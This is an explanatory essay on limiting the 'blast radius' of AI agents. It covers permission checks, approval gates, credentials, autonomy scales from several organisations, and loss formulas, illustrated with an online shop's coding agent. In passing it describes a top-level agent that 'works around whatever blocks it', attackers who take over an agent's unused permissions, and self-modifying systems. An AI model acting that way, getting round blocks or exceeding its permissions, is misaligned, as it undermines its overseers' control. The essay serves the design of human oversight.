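# Matching the autonomy of AI agents to the damage their actions can do

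## AI agents, permissions and the idea of limiting damage

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. For example, an agent can change a customer database as well as answer questions about it. Businesses already use agents as coding assistants and in customer service. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, points out that the access that makes agents useful also makes them risky, since an agent that can make payments can make a wrong one.

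Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take on its own. A common approach is to let the agent freely take actions that can do little harm, and to require permission for actions that could do a lot of harm, or forbid them. Engineers call the harm an action could do its "blast radius."

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. People also apply the label to systems that only call a tool when prompted, and to systems that change their behaviour over time. The disagreement matters less for permissions, because a program that can send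 money needs a limit on payments whichever definition it meets.

### From a failing test to a live change

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing test and then deploy. The test is a small program that checks whether the shop's code rounds invoice totals correctly. Deploying means putting the corrected code on the servers that customers use.

The model can't do any of this directly, because it only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how the work is divided. The developer of an application specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs and outputs take. The model picks an operation and writes a structured request for it, known as a tool call. Other code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can act on it. In the shop's case, the first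 call might name a tool for running commands and give the command that starts the tests as its input. The error message is returned to the model, which then requests the file with the rounding code, an edit to one line, and another run of the tests, which now pass. The deployment is one more call with the same form as the others, consisting of the name of a tool and a line of text.

Lassiter and Bent define a tool call as a response by the agent that triggers a tool to run. For permissions, it is better to count the request itself as the tool call, whether or not anything runs, because a check can refuse the request before the tool runs.

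Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a check of this kind. Anthropic explains that the permission rules are binding because Claude Code enforces them, rather than the model. The developer's instructions in the prompt, or in a standing file that the model reads, influence what the model attempts but do not change what the program allows. A rule can also apply to only some uses of a tool. For example, the developer can leave the command-running tool available and block only calls that begin with the command for deleting files.

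According to Anthropic, several such checks run in order, and each can decide the call, pass it along, or send it to a function the developer has written for the remaining cases. Custom scripts called hooks run first. A hook can refuse a call outright, but a call it approves is still subject to the rules that deny calls or ask for approval. The developer also chooses a mode, which sets how much the agent may do without a prompt. The modes range from one that reviews every action to one that bypasses most prompts, but Anthropic notes that a rule denying a call blocks it in every mode.

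Suppose the developer at the shop lets the agent read files, edit them and run tests without asking, blocks it from deleting anything, and requires it to ask before deploying. The first dozen calls go through in a minute or two. The deployment call stops at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or a separate program allows it. The developer reviews the changed line and the proposed command, then approves the deployment.

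After a command passes the permission check and leaves the agent, the shop's servers must still accept it. They require a credential, a key or token that proves to one system that a request from another is authorized. If the agent's credential works only on the test servers, the live servers will reject the deployment even if the developer approved it. But if the agent runs with the developer's own credential, and the developer can erase the customer database, the database will also accept a command from the agent to erase it.

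Under least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. For this task, the credential would let its holder release a new version of the invoice code and do nothing else.

Then the servers load the new code. Before this, a mistake would have affected only the developer's working copy. Now, if the fix rounds every total up instead of to the nearest cent, it overcharges each customer who orders until someone notices and restores the old version.

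The agent did a few things during the task, but it could have done many others. An agent's action space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, whether or not it was asked to. IMDA describes the main ways this space grows. A tool may work only in a sandbox, an enclosed environment from which it cannot affect any other system, or it may reach the company's internal systems or outside services. Within each system, it may only read, or it may also write. The action space is widest when the agent can use a computer with a browser, because it can then click and type to do anything a person at that computer could do. A tool that runs arbitrary commands, like the one in the example, allows almost as much.

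IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space, which its tools and permissions determine, from its autonomy. Autonomy is how far the agent may decide and act without a person, and it depends on the agent's instructions and the amount of human involvement. Two agents at the shop could have the same tools and credentials, while one follows a detailed written procedure and stops for approval and the other is told to use its own judgement. A company can also shrink the action space without changing how closely people supervise. IMDA observes that a company which splits work among several specialised agents can limit each one's tools and permissions separately, so the agent that edits the invoice code need not be able to deploy it.

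### Where "blast radius" comes from

The blast radius of an explosion is the distance from its source within which it has an effect. Engineers borrowed the term for cloud computing, the renting out of computers and storage over the internet, where it means the share of a system that one fault or break-in affects.

In *Millions of Tiny Databases*, Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020) describe how their employer, the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), adopted the idea. When AWS started building in 2006, it judged its systems by the percentage of time they were available, such as 99.95%. That percentage does not distinguish an outage that hit a few customers from one that hit them all. Over the following years, AWS kept trying to make outages rare and short, but it also began trying to reduce the number of customers and resources each one affected. It called this second aim blast radius reduction.

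An outage on 21 April 2011 shaped the design that the paper presents. A wrongly executed network change made 13% of the storage volumes (rented disks) in one group of data centres unavailable. Before a volume's data could be copied again, the machines involved had to establish, through a central control system, which copy was the primary one. As more machines failed, the control system had to handle more of these requests, failed requests led to retries, and the system became overloaded. It also handled customers' ordinary storage commands, so a fault in one location disrupted commands across the region.

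To avoid relying on one central database, Brooker and colleagues built a system of a very large number of tiny ones, called cells. Each cell keeps the records for a single storage volume on seven machines and does not coordinate with any other cell. Each machine serves more than one cell, but the system tries to give each machine a different mix. The design is meant to limit the loss to one cell if a malformed instruction crashes the software on all seven of its machines.

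AWS now recommends the pattern to its customers and compares it to a ship's bulkheads, which divide the hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one and the ship stays afloat. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* gives the example of ten cells that share a hundred requests evenly. If one cell fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected. The same guidance suggests introducing changes one cell at a time. If the shop had released its new rounding code to a tenth of its customers first, the overcharging would have been limited to that tenth, provided someone noticed it before the next release. The 90% figure depends on the cells being independent of each other, whereas in 2011 the problem spread through a component that everything shared.

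People who deploy AI agents understandably took up this vocabulary, since a bulkhead works whatever made the hole, and they too can limit what a fault can reach without having to predict it. They use "blast radius" slightly differently, though. Cloud engineers speak of the blast radius of a failure and reduce it through the layout of the system. People who deploy agents ask about the blast radius of an action before it happens, to decide whether to allow it. As a working definition, the blast radius of an action is the damage it could do before someone stops or undoes it, counting everything it can reach.

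### An older rule about automation

Deciding how much to leave to a machine is a much older problem than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, which people used for searching the seabed and recovering objects. They were interested in supervisory control, where a person directs a partly autonomous machine instead of steering its every movement. Their report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contains a scale of ten levels that engineers still cite. In paraphrase:

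1. The person makes the whole decision and hands over only the execution.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
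7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether the person should hear of it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

An approval gate is level 5. At the shop, the deployment ran at that level, while the edits and test runs before it came closer to level 7, since the agent made them unasked and the developer could see the results. One request can thus involve several levels, which makes it awkward to give a whole agent a single number. (Newer scales, written for AI agents, cut up the ground differently.)

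The ten levels describe the options but don't recommend one. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) aimed to provide a basis for choosing. They first divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, the shop's agent could read the error message, diagnose the problem and choose the remedy by itself, but wait for a person's approval before applying it.

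Their main test for a degree of automation was its effect on the people who work with it, such as whether they keep their attention and their skills. They pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work off them. Their next two criteria were how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action does. They defined risk as the harm from an error multiplied by its probability. Where risk is low, they thought high automation was even desirable, because a person who must attend to every trivial decision has less attention for the serious ones. Where risk is high, they were more cautious. But they allowed for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond and waiting for approval would be dangerous, as when a nuclear plant automatically inserts its control rods to bring a failing reactor to a safe state.

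The theory of automation at first treated how serious an action's consequences could be as a secondary consideration, but this is now central to the discussion of AI agents.

### The rule and what it assumes

The more damage an action could do before someone stops or undoes it, the less freely an agent may take it. IMDA's framework follows the same reasoning. It lists the scope of an agent's actions and their reversibility among the factors that determine risk, and recommends human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps. Part of the rule's appeal is practical. IMDA acknowledges that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them, so it makes sense to focus oversight on the actions that could do the most harm.

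At the shop, the rule would let the agent read and edit the working copy freely, require approval before deployment, and deny the agent access to the customer database. This arrangement works only if four conditions hold.

1. Autonomy can be set separately from ability. A model may be perfectly capable of deploying code, and the shop can still withhold the freedom to do so while getting good use out of the rest of its skill.
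2. Someone, or some program, can estimate the damage beforehand. The deployment call has to land in the right category while it is still a line of text, before anyone has seen its effects.
3. Controls outside the model can bound the damage. Permission checks and credentials have to hold whatever the model attempts, and whether it attempts it through a misunderstanding, a planning error or an attacker's instructions.
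4. Review reduces the damage that remains possible within those bounds. When the developer, or an automated reviewer in the developer's place, looks at a proposed deployment, a harmful one has to stand a real chance of being stopped.

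## What autonomy levels measure and where the scales disagree

An agent's autonomy is its freedom to decide and act without a person. Autonomy differs from capability, which is what the agent can do, such as find the bug, write a working fix and deploy it. It also differs from authority, which is what the agent's permissions let it reach. At the shop, a better model would raise the agent's capability, a new credential would extend its authority, and removing an approval gate would increase its autonomy. The shop could make any one of these changes without the others, so under these definitions a company can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

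Writers on agents use other words for much the same things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It defines "agency" separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. AWS's guide to securing agents, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also separates the two, but uses agency to mean the actions that a company enables and permits a system to take. Both senses of agency are close to the action space, and authority is the part of the action space that permissions determine.

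Having permission to take an action doesn't mean an agent should take it. Companies can give trusted employees wide permissions partly because employees hold back when an action seems wrong, out of professional duty or fear for their jobs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) notes that software has no such restraint by nature, and proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever the evidence that justified it stops applying. For example, an agent that passed its tests in calm markets might lose the right to trade alone when prices swing violently, even if its model and credentials haven't changed.

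### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. They follow one agent through five levels, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent helps on demand by suggesting search terms when the user opens a browser, summarising reports and completing lines of code. It leaves judgements, such as which data source to trust, to the user, and acts only when the user asks or approves. Microsoft Copilot is one example.

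At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. The two then work in parallel, and the user can change or take over the agent's work at any point. OpenAI's Operator is a level 2 agent.

The user becomes a consultant at level 3. The agent plans and carries out most of the work over long stretches, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which part of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to take over or edit the output directly. Google's Gemini Deep Research works this way.

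At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for an opinion on it. It involves the user only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it lacks a password, or when a consequential action needs approval. The user can specify these actions beforehand. In the example, the agent picks its own data sets and proposes a casual report in bullet points, which the user accepts or rejects. At level 3 it might have asked what sort of report the user wanted. Feng and colleagues put Devin, a programming agent, at level 4.

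At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The agent makes every decision and works around whatever blocks it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but consider them useful in sandboxes and on tasks so complex that a user's interventions demonstrably make the result worse.

Much of this scale concerns whose judgement shapes the work, and only some of it concerns harm. For example, the choice between bullet points and full paragraphs helps separate level 3 from level 4, though that choice is unlikely to cause damage. Only the sign-off at level 4 bears on damage, and it depends on somebody knowing which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions, since an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not reliably recognise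 them.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Because the same agent can work at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that its developers choose how autonomous it is. Developers can make a very capable agent consult the user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

They argue against earlier frameworks, which they read as suggesting that powerful capabilities are beneficial only at the higher levels. One of these is "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which first appeared in 2023. Its autonomy table has six steps, named for the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Morris and colleagues matched the steps to the levels of capability that make them possible, but they too left room for choosing a lower step than the technology allows.

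The oil company ExxonMobil has two separate scales, one for what a system can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5), as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. At A1 the agent carries out a small task when a person asks it to. At A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts only if a person approves the action, the action can be reversed, or some other measure limits the harm. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 people set only the policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

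To assign a level, reviewers first assess the system's capability, which determines the highest level of autonomy it can have. They then consider whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

Zheng and colleagues report two systems that the company gives less autonomy than their capabilities allow. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them. It could pursue that goal by itself (C4), but it runs at A3 because a bad job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 new field reports a year. It can act (C3), but the company only lets it advise (A2) because installing equipment of the wrong size down a well can't be undone.

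These cases show that a company can withhold autonomy from a capable system and still find it worth deploying. They are weaker evidence that the company chose the right levels. Zheng and colleagues describe their own employer's framework, and they give no figures for errors avoided or for the work people now do because the agents are not allowed to.

The scales also disagree somewhat about how independent autonomy and capability are. In ExxonMobil's scheme, a C3 system can never exceed A3, while Feng and colleagues would let a weak agent run unsupervised if the task is narrow enough. Safin and Balta (2026) explain in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that some limit is necessary because people catch fewer mistakes when they supervise less, so the deployer has to restrict the agent to what it can handle reliably without them. A company can always give an agent less autonomy than its capability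 would support, but it can safely give more only where the agent can do little harm.

### Certificates for autonomy

To let outsiders check an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it behaves at the stated level and no higher. That body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed, because either change could affect how it behaves.

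Other developers and agents could read these certificates when they combine agents into a larger system. A system with only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and one with only level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a tester gives the approvals typical of level 4, then the advice typical of level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The resulting level shows the least human involvement the agent needs to do the tasks.

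This is a poor match for the certificate because an agent that fails alone may have stopped to ask for approval or may have carried on and got the task wrong. Both agents would receive a level below 5, but only the one that stopped would have waited for a person before doing damage. A certificate of "no higher than level 3" needs evidence that the agent stops, and the best evidence would be a check outside the model that makes it stop.

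Even an accurate certificate can mislead about risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns money by itself, and a level 4 agent that can do the same once a user clicks to approve. In a safety test run without a user, the level 4 agent would look safer because it would fail the task with no one to approve it, though in practice the two are about equally risky.

### One agent on seven scales

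Suppose the shop has come to trust its agent and now lets it write and deploy code without asking, but the agent must still ask before deleting data. The agent's place on the scales described so far is fairly clear, but other organisations have published their own scales.

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) reserves "autonomous" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight". It calls a system "automated" if it works without human intervention under specified conditions, and "heteronomous" if it operates under outside control or oversight.

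The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has no official autonomy scale, but its chief executive sketched one in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). Reavis modelled it on the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At Level 0 the system only informs people. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries and refers anything beyond them to a person. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies and step in when they see one. At Level 5 the agent can set its own goals.

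AWS sorts agents into four scopes, which it illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In scope 1, the agent can look for a free time but can't change anything. In scope 2, it sends the invitation after the user approves. In scope 3, the user requests a meeting and the agent books it without asking for approval. In scope 4, the agent reads in the summary of an earlier call that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without any request.

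Shajari also defines levels of autonomy, from A0 to A4, but intends them for agents that trade on financial markets, not as a universal scale.

| Scale | The shop's agent | What decides its place | What the level describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5, "approver" | The user steps in only for blockers and consequential actions | The user's role |
| "Levels of AGI" | Closest to step 4 of 0–5, "expert" | The AI drives the work and a person gives guidance | The AI's role, matched to its capability |
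| ISO/IEC | Automated and heteronomous, not autonomous | It works towards a goal that people set, under their control | Freedom from outside control |
| Reavis | Level 3 of 0–5, "conditional" | It acts alone within a boundary and asks at the edge | The form of human control |
| AWS | Scope 3 of 4 | It makes changes without approval for each one | Permissions and oversight together |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 of 5 if the shop can reverse its deployments, otherwise A4 | Unapproved actions at A3 need a way back or some other protection | What the organisation allows |
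| Shajari | No place | The levels belong to a set of rules for trading | One of several limits on authority |

Some of these placements are easy. Reavis's example of Level 3 is almost the same case, an agent that may modify configuration files but not delete them. Others take some interpretation. In scope 2, AWS requires approval for all actions of consequence and exempts only read-only actions. A deployment changes the live shop, so an agent that deploys without approval doesn't fit scope 2, even if it asks before deletions. AWS draws the same line in its public-sector guidance. In scope 2 a person approves each action before it runs, and in scope 3 the agent acts by itself within defined boundaries.

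The ExxonMobil scale is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on what counts as reversing a deployment. The shop can restore the old version of its code in a minute, but it can't so easily undo the overcharging of customers who ordered in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's changes to a code repository as reversible and control commands for a chemical plant as irreversible, and a live deployment falls somewhere between the two.

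### Role, ability or permission

The shop's agent is one level below the top of one scale, in the middle of another, and not autonomous at all on a third, partly because the scales' levels describe different things.

Feng and colleagues define levels by the user's role, so adding an approval gate changes the level even if the agent stays the same. At the other extreme, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses a classification that depends only on how the system is built, so an approval gate makes no difference. The classification ranges from deterministic systems, whose behaviour is fixed and transparent, to "autopoietic" ones, which can modify or replicate themselves. ExxonMobil's allowed levels reflect what the company is prepared to take responsibility for, which depends on neither the machine alone nor the user alone.

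The same label can also mean different things on different scales, which adds to the confusion. "Levels of AGI" ranks "consultant" below "collaborator" because the consultant is the AI, and an AI that only gives advice when asked is less autonomous than one that shares the work. Feng and colleagues rank "consultant" above "collaborator" because their consultant is the user.

Labels made of a letter and a number are even easier to confuse. At ExxonMobil, an A2 agent only gives advice. In *ARC* (2026), a scheme for governing robots, A2 is "supervised task autonomy", so the robot acts. *ARYA* (2026) describes an AI architecture with its own six levels. Its A3 requires human approval before the system executes anything, whereas ExxonMobil's A3 allows reversible actions without approval. A contract that limits an agent to "A3" without naming the scale could therefore require a person to approve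 every action, or let the agent take most of them alone.

Permission is the most useful of these meanings for a company deciding what an agent may do, because it is the one the company controls directly. But software has to enforce the permission. Reavis warns that a policy may confine an agent to development systems while nothing stops it from changing the live ones. That agent's action space is large even though its assigned level is modest.

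### Agent, task or action

Most of the scales assign one level to a whole system, but *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) ties autonomy to a task. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task if, without the user's help, it can translate a request to perform that task into a sequence of actions that fulfils the request. The shop's agent might then be autonomous with respect to repairing a test but not redesigning the database. Autonomy also depends on the conditions in which a system can work. A car that can complete a journey in dense city traffic is more autonomous than one that needs a clear motorway, even if both drive without human help.

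A task is still too large a unit for setting permissions. If the developer asks the agent to tidy up old customer records, the agent will read, edit and delete records, and the shop wants a person involved only in the deletions. On Reavis's scale the agent is at Level 3 for deployments and at Level 1 for deletions, where a person approves each one. Reavis also raises this problem and asks how the level could vary by action without making the scheme unwieldy. Safin and Balta handle it by referring to the effective autonomy at a particular step. Adding a fixed checkpoint moves that step towards level 4, and removing it moves the step towards level 5.

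Setting the level for each kind of tool call fits the way permission checks work, but a rule on one kind of call is only as effective as the limits on other actions that could have the same effect. The shop's agent must ask before it deletes data, but it is also allowed to write and deploy code. If the live program has the right to erase customer records, a faulty deployment could erase them without the agent making a call that the deletion rule covers.

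Zheng and colleagues found a related problem when they assessed the system that repairs sensor data. They rated each of its component agents C3, but together the agents could break a goal into parts, diagnose a fault and start the repair, which made the whole system C4. They therefore recommend judging the system as a whole rather than its parts. A company that sets permissions call by call would need to give each kind of call its own level and then look at what the permitted calls could do in combination.

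### Where the consequences go

Some scales define their levels partly by how serious an action is. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for company computer systems, a Level 3 system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. A Level 4 system also carries out highly critical actions, but they must be reversible and within a bounded domain. Similarly, on ExxonMobil's scale, systems first take irreversible actions without individual approval at A4.

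A combined level lets an auditor see from one number that a system may take serious actions on its own. But it makes the blast radius rule hard to apply, because that rule bases an agent's freedom on the damage it could do. If a high level already means freedom to take damaging actions, the deployer has to judge the damage before assigning the level, so the level can't guide that judgement.

Safin and Balta keep two scales. For autonomy they adapt the five levels of Feng and colleagues. For agency they add five more:

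1. The agent only reasons about material that someone supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It reads from outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Safin and Balta argue that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A payment that a manager has approved is just as hard to recover as one that nobody approved. Keeping the two scales separate lets them describe an agent that continuously monitors new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page, with almost full autonomy but no power to alter an official record. They consider this acceptable even under strict regulation. They also accept the opposite arrangement, in which a powerful tool updates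 records or sends formal notices only when a person triggers each step.

AWS notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but both rise together across its four scopes, from none to limited to high to full, so neither combination has a natural place. The agent that monitors legislation is read-only like scope 1, but runs by itself like scope 4.

Separate axes also let a rating on one limit the rating on another. *ARC* rates robots by autonomy and by how close their physical contact with people is. A robot that gives physical assistance can go no higher than A2 and needs live supervision, and one that performs clinical procedures can go no higher than A1. ALFUS, an older model from the US standards institute NIST, also described unmanned vehicles on several axes: independence from people, complexity of the mission and difficulty of the environment. These axes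 describe how hard the job is, but a simple job in an easy environment, such as deleting a database, can still do great damage.

Safin and Balta's agency scale comes closer to measuring damage, but it leaves out the size of the damage. Payments of one dollar and of a million dollars are both at level 5, as are all irreversible changes, however many people they affect. The shop's agent would be at autonomy level 4 and agency level 5, but those two numbers don't show that its deletions need approval while its deployments go ahead without it.

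### Unsupervised, or free to change its goals

In ordinary usage, an autonomous agent is one that works without supervision. The ISO/IEC definition is much stricter. If the shop removed its last approval gate and also let the agent delete data, the agent would still be pursuing goals the developer sets, within permissions the shop controls, so it would count as highly automated but not autonomous under the standard. The shop's owner could truthfully tell a customer that the company uses no autonomous AI, and the customer would probably take this to mean that someone supervises the company's AI.

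The newer scales disagree about how much an agent at the top level can decide or change for itself. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent decides how to do the task, but the user still supplies the task. At ExxonMobil's A5, people authorise the policies before the agent starts. Reavis's Level 5 agent can set goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour, and Reavis does not think any business should deploy one yet. *ARYA* most clearly separates full automation within constraints, which is its A5, from self-modification, which is its A6. An A6 system changes its own architecture and algorithms, subject to formal proofs and authorisation by a safety component.

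AWS's scope 4 is somewhere in between. The agent that books a meeting after reading a call summary starts work without a request, which AWS counts as full autonomy, but people chose its trigger and purpose. Few people would say a thermostat has its own goals, though it also starts by itself.

The difference between working unsupervised and changing goals matters for limiting damage because it determines how long an assessment stays valid. An unsupervised agent with a fixed purpose can do a great deal of harm, but the deployer can examine that purpose in advance. An agent that changes its purpose may leave the domain where it was tested. The boundary is not sharp. Shajari describes systems that refine their own prompts, skills and memory as they work, while keeping the same identity and credentials. None of these changes need amount to a new goal, but enough of them could make the original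 approval out of date.

### The case against levels

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop trying to define autonomy by levels. The board argued that such definitions drew attention to the machine, when the focus should be on how people and machines work together. They also suggested that a system operates at one level for a whole mission, although it may perform several functions at once and need a person for only some of them.

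The complaint about attention applies less to Feng and colleagues' levels, which are about the user, but the one about single levels applies to nearly every scale in the table. The shop's agent, for example, deploys at one level and deletes at another, possibly within the same minute.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the problems of self-driving cars, raises the more basic difficulty that autonomy is relational, so calling something autonomous requires saying what it is independent of. The shop's agent can deploy without the developer's approval, but it depends on the developer for its task, on the shop for its credentials and on another company for its model. You can't tell from a number between 0 and 5 which of these dependencies has been removed.

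In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use their own set of autonomy levels but object to developing agents at the top one. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep meaningful human oversight, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

This is plausible when agents have the same permissions, since each decision people give up is one fewer chance to catch an error. There are exceptions, such as emergencies where waiting for a person is itself dangerous. The argument is weaker when agents have different permissions. Safin and Balta's agent, which reads legislation unsupervised, is surely less dangerous than a closely supervised agent that can make irreversible changes, if the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes.

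How much Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit also depends on the scale. Their highest level is a system that writes and runs new code. The shop's agent does that every day, so it could count as fully autonomous even though it must ask before deletions. It is a level 4 agent with an active approver on the scale of Feng and colleagues. A law against "fully autonomous agents" would need to specify the powers it covers.

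The main reply to the sceptics is that levels help assign responsibility. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposes a taxonomy for agents to structure the discussion of who is liable when an agent causes harm, using the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. Reavis likewise credits the driving levels with giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a common vocabulary for liability. A scale used this way can be fairly coarse, because it only needs to identify whose decision to examine.

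ExxonMobil's scale is designed to do this. At A1, the person who called on the agent corrects its mistakes. At A3, a failure is an unwanted action the agent takes under someone's supervision. Failures at A4 more often come from a faulty goal or constraint, and those at A5 from a failure of governance. At the shop, an investigation into a harmful deletion would begin with the developer who approved it, while one into a harmful deployment would begin with whoever decided that deployments needed no approval.

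Autonomy levels assign people roles in advance, which is useful but open to abuse. The driving standard, which ISO also publishes, gives cruise control as an example. A driver who stops watching the road while it is on still has the role of driver, because the role depends on the system's design rather than the driver's behavior. That is fair if the driver could have watched the road. But a company could use the same reasoning to hold one developer responsible for every one of several hundred approval requests a day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

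## What counts as the blast radius of an action

The blast radius of an action is the total loss it could cause, across everything it can reach, before someone stops or undoes its effects. It depends on the credential the action uses and the state of the system when it runs, and it includes the time and money needed to undo the effects. A company that grants agents autonomy according to the damage they could do needs to measure blast radius separately, because an autonomy level describes only how freely an agent may act.

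Suppose the online shop takes 200 orders an hour, and its agent releases code that overcharges each customer by 50 cents. The shop notices after ten hours. By then the fault has affected 2,000 orders and customers have lost $1,000. Restoring the old code takes a minute, but each refund costs the shop $2 in card fees and staff time, or $4,000 in all. Once the customers have their money back, the loss that remains is that $4,000. As a formula:

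loss = reach × severity × time to detection − what the repair recovers + what the repair costs

Reach is the number of people, records or systems affected (here, 200 orders an hour), and severity is the harm to each one. The multiplication works for harm that builds up at a steady rate. A deletion destroys records at once, so detecting it early helps only if someone can restore them.

The blast radius of a command depends on where and when it runs. If the agent only has a credential for the test servers, the faulty release overcharges nobody. In production during a sale, when orders come in ten times as fast, the same release does ten times as much harm per hour. Permissions that the agent doesn't normally use also count. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare them to the unused part of a borrower's credit line, which banks treat partly as money already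 at risk because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it. An attacker who takes over an agent will likewise use the permissions that the agent doesn't.

Some writers use the term more narrowly. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, use "blast radius" for reach alone and account for severity and recovery separately. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, uses it for how far effects spread through systems that depend on each other. A software supplier's figure for blast radius may therefore be a count of records, which doesn't show how much harm losing them would do.

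### Likelihood, sensitivity and permission

A large blast radius doesn't mean an accident is likely. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Their severity factor already allows for the chance of detecting and repairing the harm, so the last two factors together correspond to the blast radius as defined here. A more reliable model lowers the probability, but a bad release still overcharges just as many customers. An approval gate also lowers the probability because it stops some harmful actions, but the ones it misses do as much damage as before. An alarm that detects the overcharging within ten minutes reduces the blast radius.

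The factors are separate but tend to get worse together. An attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides evidence that would lead to early detection, and looks for ways to extend the agent's reach. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found an average loss of $1,775 per customer session, about twice the $838 they got by multiplying the factors' averages.

Some definitions build likelihood into the blast radius. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) adds up the services an action could affect, weighting each by its traffic and by the probability that the action degrades it. If a change is very unlikely to break the payment system, that system adds little to the change's score, even if a break would stop every sale.

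*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents recognise risk, separates the sensitivity of a target from the number of things affected, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can restore them. Permanently deleting unimportant temporary files is irreversible but involves nothing sensitive. A load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, may hold no secrets, yet many systems fail if it stops. An agent that looks up one patient's record to answer that patient's question handles very sensitive data, but the blast radius is small as long as the record goes nowhere else.

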